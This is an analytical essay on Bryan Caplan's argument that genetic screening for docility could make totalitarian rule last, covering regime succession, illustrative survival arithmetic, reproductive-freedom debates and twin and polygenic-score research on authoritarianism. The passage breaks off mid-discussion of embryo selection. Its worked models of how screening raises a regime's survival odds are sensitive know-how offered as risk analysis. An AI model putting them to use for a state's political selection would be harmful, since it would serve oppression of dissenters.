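# Genetic screening for docility and the risk of lasting totalitarian rule

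## Caplan's account of how totalitarian regimes end

Some totalitarian regimes softened or fell because a new generation of leaders no longer believed in them. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argued that a totalitarian state could one day use genetic testing to keep independent-minded people out of power, and could eventually breed a population too docile to resist. A state that could identify doubters early might last far longer than any totalitarian state has so far.

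Caplan made the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Most of the other contributors were natural scientists writing about dangers such as asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology. Caplan asked whether totalitarianism should be counted among these global risks.

### What the terms mean

A totalitarian regime tries to control every important part of life and to remake its people. Caplan emphasizes the second aim. In *The totalitarian threat*, he wrote that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century and needed only a small part of that brutality to stay in power. The rest served to turn ordinary people into "willing servants of their rulers". People do not want to change that deeply, so the regime has to threaten them, and it makes the threats believable by carrying them out on a massive scale. Some resist anyway.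 Others cannot change what the regime objects to, such as having aristocratic parents, and for them the regime builds special prisons or turns to mass murder. The historian Richard Pipes lists the usual features of totalitarianism: an all-embracing ideology, a single party under a leader, police terror, control of the media and the armed forces, and a centrally commanded economy. Caplan derives all of them from the aim of changing human nature.

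Rulers could pursue that aim more quietly through breeding. Caplan told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in the podcast interview *Economist Bryan Caplan thinks education is mostly pointless showing off*, that if rulers "just bred people to like the totalitarianism", the result would still be a "terrible hellish dystopia".

An authoritarian regime, by contrast, mainly tries to keep power. An account on the political scientist Yascha Mounk's site credits this use of the word largely to Juan Linz, a Spanish scholar who had lived under Franco and saw that Franco's Spain was undemocratic but differed considerably from Nazi Germany or Stalin's Russia. Authoritarian rule worries Caplan much less because people have lived under it for most of history and still led meaningful lives.

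Stable totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that lasts for many centuries or without end. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the term to a global regime, and Caplan's probability estimate likewise concerns a world government that lasts a thousand years or more. This would be one form of lock-in, in which some feature of a civilisation, such as who rules or by what values, stays fixed for a very long time. The philosopher Toby Ord counts a dystopia with no way out as an existential risk even though humanity survives it, because later generations lose the chance of a good future. A risk factor makes a catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Genetic screening is a risk factor in Caplan's argument because it could help a regime to lock itself in.

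### Inherent or accidental

In extracts from the chapter that he posted on the economics site Econlib (2005), Caplan asked whether the short life of totalitarian regimes was "inherent or accidental". If it was inherent, totalitarianism is probably not a global catastrophic risk, but if it was accidental, later rulers could study what went wrong and stay in power indefinitely.

Mathematical models give some support to the idea of an inherent weakness. In *The Dictator Dilemma* (2023), the ruler governs based on a distorted picture of the country. A long reign goes well only if the ruler lets competent advisers govern, allows them to retract statements without punishment, and listens to genuinely diverse opinions. The author knows of no autocracy that ever worked like that, and concludes that all realistic ones are "inherently unstable". But the argument concludes with the "degradation of society",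 which can happen without the ruler falling. One family has kept power in North Korea through decades of poverty and bad government.

*Quantifying the \`end of history' through a Bayesian Markov-chain approach* (2022) presents a different model, which uses data on past regimes to treat a country's political system as a random walk along a scale from full autocracy to full democracy. In 100,000 simulated histories for each starting point, the share of full autocracies still standing dropped below 1% after 287 years. Full democracies took 1,450 years to reach the same level, and their expected lifetime was about three times as long. These results suggest that a full autocracy is very unlikely to last a thousand years, but they assume a world like the past one, with many competing states and no genetic tests. The scale also does not separate totalitarian rule from ordinary authoritarian rule.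 If Caplan is right, the danger comes from changes that would make totalitarian regimes more likely to last.

In an early essay in *Totalitarianism*, Caplan (1994) used the word "totalitarian" more broadly, describing medieval Christianity as the beginning of the West's first totalitarian civilisation. In that sense, totalitarianism has already lasted for centuries, though medieval Europe had neither the single party nor the command economy on Pipes's list.

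### How the regimes ended

Foreign armies ended the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years and ended with Germany's defeat in the Second World War. According to figures from 80,000 Hours, the Khmer Rouge under Pol Pot ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of the population before Vietnam invaded. Caplan pointed out to Wiblin and Harris that Cambodia had no nuclear weapons, and he doubts that outsiders could remove a well-established totalitarian ruler who had them.

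The Soviet regime became less brutal without a foreign invasion after Stalin died in 1953. Within weeks, Caplan said in the same interview, the new leaders made radical changes that Stalin would have shot people for suggesting. The killing fell sharply, and the Communist Party went on ruling until 1991. In a blog post, Caplan (2010) blamed the final collapse on Gorbachev's generation, half-hearted Communists who "just weren't evil enough to retain power". He argued that Stalin, in the same position, would have murdered a few million people, beginning with active dissidents, and stayed in power.

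One reader of that post, Jayson Virissimo, asked how such a man had come to power when a totalitarian system ought to filter him out. Caplan gave something like an answer in a later discussion on Econlib. He argued that revolutions select for "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers", while established regimes attract careerists who avoid risk and are slightly squeamish. After two generations, the careerists vastly outnumber the believers. On this account, Gorbachev did not see that his reforms were dangerous until only mass murder could have kept him in power, and he would not resort to it. A reader called KevinDC suggested that the first dictator also eliminates everybody who is almost as ruthless as he is, so nobody like that is left to succeed him.

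ChinaFile's *The Anatomy of Collapse*, an essay from the *New York Review of Books*, reads the Soviet case differently, emphasizing that Gorbachev inherited a country that had lost a sixty-year competition with the West and would decline without drastic economic reform. This partly fits Caplan's account, since he also thinks the comparison with the West weakened the leaders' faith. The two accounts disagree about whether a more ruthless leader could have kept the regime going in a failing economy. North Korea suggests that one could have, although it never had an empire to hold together.

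After Mao died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let people in China resume fairly normal lives and began to move the country towards a market economy. Caplan regards this as luck, because China could have had a second Maoist fanatic. He guesses that Deng lost his revolutionary faith when Red Guards crippled his son. Caplan said in 2018 that the word "totalitarian" no longer fitted China, but the economist Chenggang Xu calls it a "totalitarian superpower" in *Institutional Genes* (2025). If Xu is right, a totalitarian regime that dates from 1949 has survived several successions, and Caplan has one fewer case of a successor who ended totalitarian rule.

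The Chinese case also shows that a leader can lose faith in the ideology and keep the will to use force, though Caplan tends to treat faith and will as one thing. Deng gave up Mao's programme but was still willing to use force, as the killings around Tiananmen Square showed in 1989. Gorbachev lacked both the faith and the will. A regime that wanted to screen its future leaders would have to decide whether to look for faith in the ideology or willingness to use force.

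Caplan leaves popular revolt off the list because he considers it a weak check on dictators. The economist Ludwig von Mises had held that dictators must follow public opinion or face overthrow. Caplan (2007), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, replied that Mises seriously overestimated the power of revolution to discipline them. If he is right, the people who can change a totalitarian regime from within are mostly those near the top. Screening the elite would then matter more than breeding a docile public, since the public posed little threat to begin with.

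### The totalitarian dilemma

The succession problem is the risk that a new leader will loosen or dismantle the regime. To outlast its founder, a regime has to overcome this risk at every succession. Caplan thinks the existence of freer countries makes this very hard, for reasons he set out in the Econlib extracts and the 2018 interview.

Totalitarian states are uncreative. At best they keep living standards constant, while other countries grow richer and turn some of the wealth into military strength. To avoid falling dangerously behind, the regime has to learn from its rivals, so some of its own people, including possible future leaders, must find out how the rivals live. They are demoralised to see that another system works better, and by the time they take over they have stopped believing in their own. The regime can instead keep its future leaders ignorant, but then it falls behind.

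The weak point is the claim that falling behind is dangerous. Caplan says that once Stalin had nuclear weapons, nothing in the outside world could have forced him to change course. If so, a nuclear-armed state can fall behind safely and keep its heirs away from foreign influence. North Korea comes close to this, and Caplan told Wiblin and Harris that he was almost ready to bet on Kim Jong-un ruling until death. So the dilemma is probably less severe for a nuclear state that only wants to survive than for one that wants to compete.

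Caplan therefore warns that the technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession", and that the political danger is movement towards world government.

A world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no richer country to envy and no foreign army to match. Its leaders could safely stay ignorant. Several totalitarian states that divided the planet between them, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would be nearly as secure. Caplan thinks such an order might last 1,000 or even 10,000 years. The legal scholar Ilya Somin, writing for the Cato Institute, has a similar fear, but his reason is that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet", because they would have nowhere to go.

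In the interview, Wiblin objected that avoiding international coordination for fear of tyranny carries its own risks, because coordination may be what keeps countries from fighting a major war or releasing a dangerous technology. Caplan accepted that there is a trade-off, but he thought the world was a long way from having enough coordination to risk tyranny, and described the United Nations' human rights declaration as mostly "hot air". Herb Kahler, a commenter on the 2005 extracts, made the underappreciated counterargument that would-be despots usually justify their powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government would not have.

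### Life extension and the test of the premise

Hereditary rule is the oldest answer to the succession problem, but it doesn't work very well. In the later Econlib exchange, a reader, John Alcorn, observed that the children of exceptionally brutal rulers will probably be less brutal than their parents because of regression to the mean. Caplan agreed that inheritance selects weakly for the hunger for power, and thought hereditary dictators were the most likely to give up power peacefully. Genetic screening would aim to select suitable successors deliberately, and later writers have proposed that AI could also solve the succession problem.

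A ruler who did not age would hardly need a successor. Stalin sponsored research into prolonging his own life, and Caplan estimates an 80% chance that he would still be ruling the Soviet Union if it had worked. Rulers are still interested in living longer. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, a microphone picked up Vladimir Putin telling Xi Jinping that people might continuously replace their organs and grow younger. Xi answered that some might live to 150 within the century. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *The Politics of Longevity* connects Putin's remark to a $26 billion Russian state programme.

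Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to measure how much difference such technology would make. He described the work to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*. Political scientists keep databases of national leaders, with scores for how authoritarian each one is. Sandberg fitted a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard tool for studying how long things last. In its general form it is

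h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h(t) is the risk of losing power at time t for a leader still in office, h₀(t) is the baseline risk, x is a characteristic such as age, and β measures how strongly that characteristic raises or lowers the risk. With the estimates in hand, one can work out how long leaders would last if they stopped ageing.

Dictators would last about four years longer than their average of roughly twelve. A dictator is in the most danger just after taking power, when he still has many enemies. The danger drops as he gets rid of competitors, stays fairly low, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively few dictators die of natural causes while in power. Most are removed by people around them who get tired of waiting.

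Sandberg called this "a little statistical model" and did not give the number of leaders or a margin of error in the interview, so the four-year figure is rough. When Wiblin had earlier put the general finding to Caplan, Caplan replied that it did not hold for "the real hardcore totalitarian ones". Of the totalitarian regimes he had named, he could think of only Pol Pot's that ended before its leader died. The Eastern European governments that fell together in 1989 were not independent cases, because they all depended on Moscow. Khrushchev lost power while alive, but he had spent his time in office winding down totalitarian rule.

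Caplan is right that an average over all dictators is weak evidence about the rare ruler with complete control, who is the one who matters for a thousand-year regime. But his own sample is a handful of men, and he comes close to excluding the failures by definition. If any ruler who is toppled counts as not yet having gained a "total stranglehold", then rulers with a stranglehold are never toppled by definition, and the historical cases are no evidence that such rulers are secure.

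According to *When Dictators Die* (2016), an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, the death of an ageing autocrat is likely to leave the system in place. A summary on ScienceBlog explains that insiders have a strong incentive to agree on a successor, because that protects their share of the spoils. The Communist parties of the Soviet Union and China both survived the deaths of Stalin and Mao, but they changed how much of life they tried to control. A study of whether regimes survive would record both cases as continuity, so this finding doesn't count against the idea that succession is decisive.

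Jacob Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at about 55. Medical progress is only one of three explanations he considers, so the rise does not show that longer lives are already prolonging dictatorships.

Sandberg's result counts against life extension as the main worry, but it does not apply to genetic screening. If most dictators lose power to their own associates, a few more decades of health will not keep them in power, but a reliable way to choose loyal associates might.

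## How state screening would remove reformers, and who should control it

Totalitarian regimes already look for disloyalty in what people say and do. An ambitious official who doubts the ideology can stay safe by keeping quiet, but his genome would be harder to disguise. Caplan quotes his chapter's passage on genetic testing in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, a post on his blog Bet On It. The passage starts from the claim that political orientation has a significant genetic component, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker.

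### From party membership to state orphanages

In the mildest version, a totalitarian regime would bar people with a genetic predisposition for critical thinking and individualism from the party. It would let them live and have children, but they could never reach power because the party would control every important post.

A more ambitious regime would change who is born. At its crudest, it could sterilise or kill carriers of "anti-party" genes, though Caplan thinks selective abortion could have the same effect. A technologically advanced regime could take over reproduction, breeding loyal citizens in test tubes and raising them in state-run "orphanages". Separating children from their parents would matter as much as controlling their genes, because parents can also pass on doubts that aren't genetic.

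Caplan adds that the same applies to cloning. Steve Sailer, a reader of his 2005 extracts on Econlib, had suggested that a cloned heir might escape the regression to the mean that weakens dynasties. Still, a clone of Stalin who grew up in a palace would not have risen through a revolution.

Caplan writes that state breeding "would not have to go on for long" before closet sceptics had almost no chance of reaching the top. He seems to underestimate how long this would take. In a 2015 comment on Econlib, a reader called Ike pointed out that changing the rules about genes would take twenty years to have an effect, and asked who plans that far ahead. Leaders would take even longer to replace. Dictators are now 65 years old on average, so the first children of a breeding programme would probably come to power about sixty years after it began. Until then, people born before the programme would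 run the country, and any of them could cancel it.

A state can start filtering its elite right away by testing adults already in line for promotion. A regime that wanted to breed a docile population would probably have to screen its leaders first in order to keep the breeding going.

### The arithmetic of succession

An example with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how much a filter would help the regime. If 20% of the candidates for the top job are secret reformers who would dismantle the regime, it has an 80% chance of surviving each succession and about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of surviving ten.

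Now suppose the regime tests every candidate. Let r be the share of reformers among the candidates, c the proportion of reformers that the test catches, and w the proportion of loyalists that it wrongly rejects. Among those who pass, the share of reformers is

r′ = r(1 − c) / [r(1 − c) + (1 − r)(1 − w)]

and the chance of surviving n successions is (1 − r′)ⁿ.

If 200 of 1,000 candidates are reformers, a test that catches 80% of reformers and wrongly rejects 20% of loyalists will pass 40 reformers and 640 loyalists. Reformers then make up 5.9% of the pool, and the regime's chance of surviving ten successions rises to about 55%. A weaker test, which catches 58% of reformers and wrongly rejects 48% of loyalists, passes 84 reformers and 416 loyalists. Reformers still make up 17% of the pool, and the regime's chance is only about 16%. The weaker test barely changes the share of reformers because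 it rejects the two groups at nearly the same rate, and if the rates were equal, the share would not change at all.

The example assumes that each new ruler is a random draw from the candidates who pass, that the candidates always include the same share of reformers, that a reformer always ends the regime, and that nothing else ends it. Some of these assumptions overstate the regime's chances. According to Caplan, careerists gradually replace believers, so the share of potential reformers would probably rise over time. The example also covers only ten successions. If each ruler lasted 25 years, a thousand-year regime would have to survive about forty, and its chance of doing so would be only about 9% even with the stronger test.

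The assumption that one reformer is enough, by contrast, understates the effect of screening, because a reforming leader usually needs allies. Suppose instead that a committee of five rules, that all five members are replaced at each succession, and that reform needs the support of three. The stronger test then cuts the chance of reform at each succession from 5.8% to about 0.2%, because it removes the reformer's allies as well as the reformer.

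| Test | Candidates rejected | Reformers among those who pass | Chance of surviving ten successions, one ruler | Chance of surviving ten successions, committee of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 11% | 55% |
| Catches 58% of reformers, wrongly rejects 48% of loyalists | 50% | 17% | 16% | 69% |
| Catches 80% of reformers, wrongly rejects 20% of loyalists | 32% | 5.9% | 55% | 98% |

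Testing the same people again would add nothing, since their genes would not have changed, but the regime could combine the result with its informers' reports. The accuracy a real genetic test could achieve largely determines which row of the table applies.

A harder problem is that the test may screen out the wrong people. Caplan's regime would exclude critical thinkers and individualists, but he blames the Soviet collapse on squeamish careerists. Such careerists would easily pass a test for conformity, and a party with more of them might be less ruthless in a crisis. Caplan could reply that conformists do not start reforms, so the crisis would never come. That is plausible if nobody around them can see an alternative, but less so if rival countries are visibly doing better and everyone else at the top has begun to talk about reform.

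### The cost in ability

Critical thinkers are useful to a regime as well as dangerous. In a 2015 comment on Daniel Klein's Econlib guest post, *Apprehensions over Designer Babies*, a reader called Indigene argued that more conformity and respect for authority might harm innovation and economic growth, so an authoritarian party whose country competes with other states may feel unable to risk them. Indigene was not sure that such parties mainly care about competition between states.

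How much the regime would lose depends on how it screens. People barred from the party can still work as scientists and engineers, but if the regime breeds such people out of the population, it loses their abilities for good. Having fewer candidates does little harm in itself. If ability follows a normal curve and the regime picks the most able of 100 candidates, halving the pool lowers the expected ability of the person chosen by only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

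The loss is much larger if the trait that the test removes is part of governing well. The ruler's need for diverse advice, described in *The Dictator Dilemma*, suggests that it is. Screening would then bring back the totalitarian dilemma in another form, because successors would be safer but the state would fall behind its rivals. Screening would therefore do the least harm to the state where succession is already least dangerous, under a world government or in a nuclear-armed state whose only goal is survival.

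### Parents or governments

Caplan does not want to ban the technology. Critics of genetic engineering often argue that private and government use both lie on a slippery slope, and in one sense he agrees. Parents allowed to screen for genetic defects will want to screen for high IQ and will soon be ordering "designer babies", and a government allowed to screen out violent temperaments will be tempted to screen for conformity.

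Caplan thinks that complete parental control would lead to a "healthier, smarter, better-looking version of the diverse world of today", because parents want different things, whereas complete government control could easily lead to a population docile enough to make totalitarianism stable. His slogan is "reproductive freedom", meaning that parents may choose whether to use the technology and governments must not interfere.

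The claim about parents is the weaker half of this argument. On Econlib, a reader, Nic, asked why parents would not be tempted to screen for conformity too. Under Klein's post, another reader, Philo, thought parents would obviously favour children who fit in with their society. Another commenter, Prakash, gave a real example of many parents making the same choice. Sex selection has distorted the ratio of boys to girls in China and India, even though India bans it. Parents under a dictatorship would have an extra reason to want an obedient child, because obedience would help keep the child out of prison. A regime might get much of the docility it wanted by rewarding conformity and leaving the choice to parents.

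Private choices could also shift everybody in a direction that nobody wants. Pajser, a reader on Econlib, argued that almost every parent would choose a son slightly more aggressive than the median, because less aggressive boys might lose out, and that the population would become more aggressive as a result. In the Bet On It post, Caplan answers fears of a genetic arms race with a photograph of his father's high school graduation. His father stands a foot taller than the grandparents, thanks to better childhood nutrition, and Caplan doubts that they minded. But height and health, unlike aggression, are good for a child whatever other children are like. Parents would still disagree about many traits, unlike a government with a single plan, so Caplan's comparison between the two probably holds, though his prediction of diversity is too confident.

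Klein, a friend and colleague of Caplan's at George Mason University, would be apprehensive even if governments stayed out of genetic screening. He thinks people would lose their sense of past standards. In a hundred years, he imagines, they would watch old videos of Mike Tyson and have to be told that people once found him menacing. He also thinks musicians, athletes and scholars would become almost separate species with little interest in one another. Klein follows Adam Smith in thinking that moral approval depends on sympathy, and he expects both to weaken. This helps Caplan's case on conformity, though, because a population that split into extremes would not be uniform.

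Klein also doubts that governments would stay out of designing babies. They got involved in schooling, and they would probably get involved here too if political disposition is partly genetic. The party in power would then have "a whole new way of reproducing itself". If the technology was expensive, people would demand that the state make access more equal. And if it weakened the ties between people, they would look to government for the connection and meaning they had lost.

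Caplan replied point by point in *Designer Babies Are Nothing to Fear*. He wrote that economic growth since 1900 has also cut people off from the past, and "good riddance". He expects designed children to feel more sympathy, because parents try hard to teach kindness. He conceded that governments might get involved but was not worried, because Western societies widely see control over reproduction as totalitarian. For example, he thinks everyone now recoils from the US Supreme Court's 1927 decision to allow compulsory sterilisation. He was more worried that Western countries would stop parents from using the technology.

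This doesn't really answer Klein. A Western court made the 1927 decision, so the attitude Caplan relies on is less than a century old, while the danger he describes in his chapter extends over a thousand years or more. One of his readers, Bostonian, replied that many people would still support compulsory sterilisation in some cases. Even if the attitude lasts in the West, it would not restrain a totalitarian state elsewhere, which could buy or copy the tests Western clinics developed for parents.

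David Henderson, who published Klein's post, pointed out that a government powerful enough to enforce a ban on private genetic engineering might be powerful enough to use the technology anyway.

### Genomic liberty

In *The principle of genomic liberty* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposes that parents have the right to choose their children's genomes, with a short list of exceptions that the state may regulate. Benson-Tilsen admits to knowing "next to nothing" about law and offers the proposal to start a discussion.

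The most direct protection against Caplan's scenario is a very strong right not to intervene, under which no law could require parents to alter a child's genome. The proposal also protects parents' freedom to choose, with good information, a child in the most disagreeable fortieth of the population and the least conscientious sixth. Benson-Tilsen thinks this profile might go with creative genius. A totalitarian party would want to keep out roughly this kind of person.

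States could ban genomic choices that make a child "supranormally obedient", but this exception covers only children who cannot communicate anything they have not been told to communicate. The exception exists because genomic liberty depends on children growing up and reporting whether their parents chose well, so that society can learn from bad choices. It does not apply to a child who is merely docile, because that child can still speak.

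But docile people might be poor witnesses, because a generation with an inborn tendency to accept its situation would probably report that all was well. This is close to what Caplan meant by breeding people to like totalitarianism. Another exception, for choices that remove "a core aspect of human nature", might cover extreme cases, since Benson-Tilsen's examples include curiosity and moral conscience. However, the proposal gives parents a strong right to move a child closer to the median on any trait. If most parents used this right, people would become more alike without any order from the state.

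### Screening would-be tyrants

Similar tools could be used to screen out future tyrants instead of future dissidents. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann discuss this idea in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which 80,000 Hours lists as further reading on stable totalitarianism. *The principle of genomic liberty* would allow some screening of this kind, because states could forbid parents to create a child with a personality so extreme that psychopathy was likely.

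In the succession example, screening out ruthless candidates would have the opposite effect to Caplan's test. If it raised the share of reformers among candidates from 20% to 30%, the regime's chance of surviving ten successions would fall from 11% to about 3%. But a ruthless regime has no reason to screen its own leaders this way, so a freer government would have to introduce the test before a tyrant took power. Whoever ran it would also decide what counts as malevolent, and could stretch the definition to cover dissent. Reproductive freedom would not prevent this, because the state would be screening adults for office, not choosing anyone's children.

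### Caplan's estimate

Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. In a 2008 Econlib post, he quoted this estimate from his chapter, along with his warning that it involves guesswork. Michael Aird, who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, cautions that it is often hard to tell exactly what people are estimating. Caplan does specify the period and the duration, but his 5% covers every route to such a government, so it doesn't show how much of the danger he attributes to genetic screening.

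If the risk is spread evenly over the thousand years, 5% is about 0.5% per century. This may be why Caplan wrote in the same post that he had never lost a night's sleep over it, and that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause. He was judging the risks by the danger to people alive today. A reader called steven objected that the end of civilisation would also destroy a future that might last billions of years. A thousand years of totalitarian rule would likewise do most of its harm to people not yet born.

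Judging by the succession arithmetic, world government matters more than genes. If 20% of candidates are reformers and there is no genetic test, a regime has almost no chance of surviving forty successions. A world government might have far fewer reformers, because there would be no freer countries to compare it with. If they made up 1% of its candidates, it would have about a 67% chance of surviving forty successions without a test. One scenario Caplan finds particularly scary is that exaggerated fears of other disasters will be used to justify creating such a government.

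## Whether docility can be predicted and selected from DNA

Caplan's warning depends on how well genetic screening works. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic, he put the chance of a lasting world totalitarian government at 10% if screening for personality traits becomes "cheap and accurate" and governments regulate it extensively. If parents keep control of the same technology, his figure falls to 3%, below his overall estimate of 5%. Reading a person's DNA is already cheap. Accuracy is harder to achieve, and Caplan's premise that political orientation has "a significant genetic component" doesn't show that screening can be accurate, because genes can explain much of the differences among people in a population even when one person's DNA predicts very little about that person.

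### What the questionnaires measure

Psychologists have no standard test of docility. The closest well-studied measure is right-wing authoritarianism (RWA), a questionnaire on submission to authority, attachment to convention and hostility to people who break it. The version in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* includes the statement "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important values children should learn". Other items are about the need for a strong leader to crush evil and the danger of abandoning tradition.

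Obedience is fairly close to what Caplan's regime would want, but attachment to tradition could work against it. A totalitarian regime sets out to remake people, and a devout traditionalist in the Russia of 1917 would have made a poor Bolshevik. Two generations later, when the party's customs had become established, the same disposition would probably have favoured the regime. According to *Right-wing authoritarianism appears to have a genetic foundation* (Dolan, 2024), people high in RWA submit to authorities they regard as legitimate. They might turn on a ruler who seemed to betray the cause.

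Selecting for RWA would also select for other traits, including social dominance orientation, a preference for a society in which some groups rank above others. *The genetic underpinnings of right-wing authoritarianism and social dominance orientation* (Kleppestø, Czajkowski and colleagues, 2024) found a genetic correlation of 0.78 between the two traits in a sample of 1,987 Norwegian twins. A correlation of 1 would mean that the same genetic differences account for both. The German study *Two sides of the same coin?* (2023) estimated it at 0.943. A population bred to obey would probably also care more about which group ranked highest, and might not be easy to govern.

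### What twin studies show

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a given population that goes with genetic differences. Twin studies estimate it without looking at anyone's DNA. Identical twins share all their DNA and fraternal twins share on average half of the DNA that varies between people, while both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If A is the genetic share of the variance and C the share due to the environment that twins have in common, the correlations between twins should be

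r(identical) = A + C

r(fraternal) = A/2 + C

so that A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]. Whatever makes identical twins differ, including errors of measurement, goes into a third share, E.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) quotes RWA correlations from an earlier German sample of 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins, corrected for measurement error. The standard twin formula gives a heritability of 56%, with 32% for the shared environment and 12% for everything else. But the formula assumes that couples do not resemble each other, and the RWA scores of the twins' parents correlated at 0.45. When people have children with partners similar to themselves, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant DNA, and the formula wrongly counts some of the genetic effect as shared environment.

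*Authoritarianism revisited* (McCourt, Bouchard and colleagues, 1999) compared 39 identical and 38 fraternal twin pairs reared apart with 423 identical and 434 fraternal pairs reared together. Genes accounted for about 50% of the variance in right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) and unshared experience for 35%. The rest could be due to the shared home or to spouses' resemblance to each other. Measures of the home that psychologists had blamed for authoritarianism correlated with RWA among people raised by biological relatives but not among adoptees, which suggests that authoritarian parents influence their children through genes as well as upbringing. Because the study included so few pairs reared apart, it is better evidence that genes affect RWA than of how large their effect is.

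The Norwegian estimate is lower. In *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems*, Kleppesto, Czajkowski and colleagues (2024) studied 708 complete twin pairs and 571 single twins. They attributed 32% of the variance in RWA to genes, 30% to the shared environment and 37% to individual experience and error, though the genetic share could be anywhere from 16% to 50%. Of the six traits studied, which included trust and altruism, only RWA showed a clear effect of the shared environment. The participants were aged 56 to 71, so any effect of their childhood homes had lasted for decades.

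Kandler and colleagues studied parents and other siblings as well as twins, which let them separate several kinds of family influence. Their 1,440 German families included 1,198 complete twin pairs, with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. After correction for measurement error, individual experience explained only 14% of the differences in RWA. Another 17% came from passive gene–environment correlation, where parents who pass on genes for conformity also raise their children in a conformist home. Parents influenced their children beyond the genes they passed on. Twins influenced each other or shared friends in ways that other siblings did not, and this effect was negligible at 15 and grew in adulthood.

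Petrova's (2026) news report, *Family environments shape authoritarian traits differently than dominance preferences*, describes conformity as "heavily influenced by household upbringing". This is a little too strong, because the 17% includes overlapping effects of genes and upbringing, and the influence that grew with age may come from friends. The right-wing authoritarianism (RWA) scale also had only four items, which were rather weakly correlated with each other.

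These figures come from Norway, Germany and the United States, and heritability would change under a totalitarian regime. If a state gave every child the same schooling and the same kind of home, people would differ less in docility, and genes would explain a larger share of the differences that remained. That would make docility more heritable but give the regime less reason to screen for it.

### From heritability to one person's DNA

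Twin studies can show that genes influence a trait without identifying which genes do. To screen people by their DNA, a regime has to know which variants matter and by how much. Researchers look for these variants using genome-wide association studies, which test millions of common variants, one at a time, for a link with the trait. A polygenic score then adds up the small estimated effects of the variants a person carries.

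Thousands of genetic variants each have a tiny effect on personality. The largest study so far, *Robust inference and correlates from genetic associations with personality* (2026), combined data on 611,037 to 1.14 million people and identified 1,260 lead variants for the standard Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). In an earlier version, *Robust inference and widespread genetic correlates from a large-scale genetic association study* (2025), common variants together explained 4.8% to 9.3% of the variance in each trait. Twin studies put the heritability of personality higher, at 30–60%.

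*Personality Genomics* (Schwaba, Nivard and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for the gap: rare variants are mostly missing from the data, short questionnaires measure personality badly, and some genetic effects are non-additive, meaning that one variant can change what another does. The third reason probably matters for RWA, since Kandler and colleagues found significant non-additive effects for it. An ordinary polygenic score misses such effects, and a breeder cannot rely on them either, because reproduction reshuffles the combinations of variants in each child.

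Polygenic scores predict personality less well than common variants would allow, because researchers have only rough estimates of each variant's effect. When *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* tested its scores on 4,532 people of European ancestry, they explained 3% of the variance in agreeableness, 2% in neuroticism, extraversion and openness, and 1% in conscientiousness. These scores would predict obedience even less well, since Kleppestø and colleagues found that the genetics of right-wing authoritarianism and political attitudes are largely separate from those of the Big Five.

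Scores for cognitive ability are much better. The score in *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* explains 16.4% of the variance in a test of fluid intelligence. According to PsyPost's *Genetic variations help explain the link between cognitive ability and liberalism*, higher scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment also predicted liberalism to some extent, even after researchers controlled for socioeconomic factors. A regime that used these scores to exclude liberals would therefore also exclude some of its most able candidates.

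Embryos from one couple are siblings, so a score helps in choosing between them only if it predicts differences between siblings. Schwaba and colleagues report that Big Five scores predict these differences as accurately as differences between strangers. Scores for education and IQ are less accurate between siblings. In 2,366 pairs of fraternal twins, they explained 60% more variance between families than within them, according to *Gene–environment correlations across geographic regions affect genome-wide association studies*. Such scores partly reflect the kind of home a child comes from. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, note that comparing siblings typically cuts the associations between scores and outcomes by more than half, and warn that even sibling comparisons do not cleanly isolate genetic effects.

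A genetic score for RWA would probably behave more like the one for education, because couples resemble each other on RWA and conformist parents run conformist homes. That would help the milder version of Caplan's scheme, in which a party screens adults. The party could use the score whether it worked through genes or through family background, though it could also look up a person's family directly. A breeding programme would lose whatever part of the prediction came from the home.

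Ancestry is another obstacle, especially for a world government. *A genome-wide investigation into the underlying genetic architecture of personality traits* found lower heritabilities for neuroticism and extraversion, and no significant variants, in participants of African ancestry. Even among Western groups, the genetics of agreeableness, which includes respectfulness and trust, varied more than those of the other four Big Five traits.

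A totalitarian state could overcome some of these limits by taking DNA from everybody. It would have more trouble measuring docility. People living under a dictatorship have good reason to give obedient answers, so a questionnaire would partly measure caution. Police files would not be much better, because they list only the dissidents who were caught. A score built on either would be worst at identifying sceptics who hide their views for decades and then take power.

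### How far selection could go

If a couple has n embryos and implants the one with the highest score, the expected gain in the trait, in standard deviations, is

gain = i × r / √2

where i is the expected highest value among n random draws from a normal distribution, and r is the correlation between score and trait. The √2 is there because siblings vary less than strangers. Only about half of the variance in a score lies between children of the same parents, so the spread among embryos is 1/√2 of the spread in the population.

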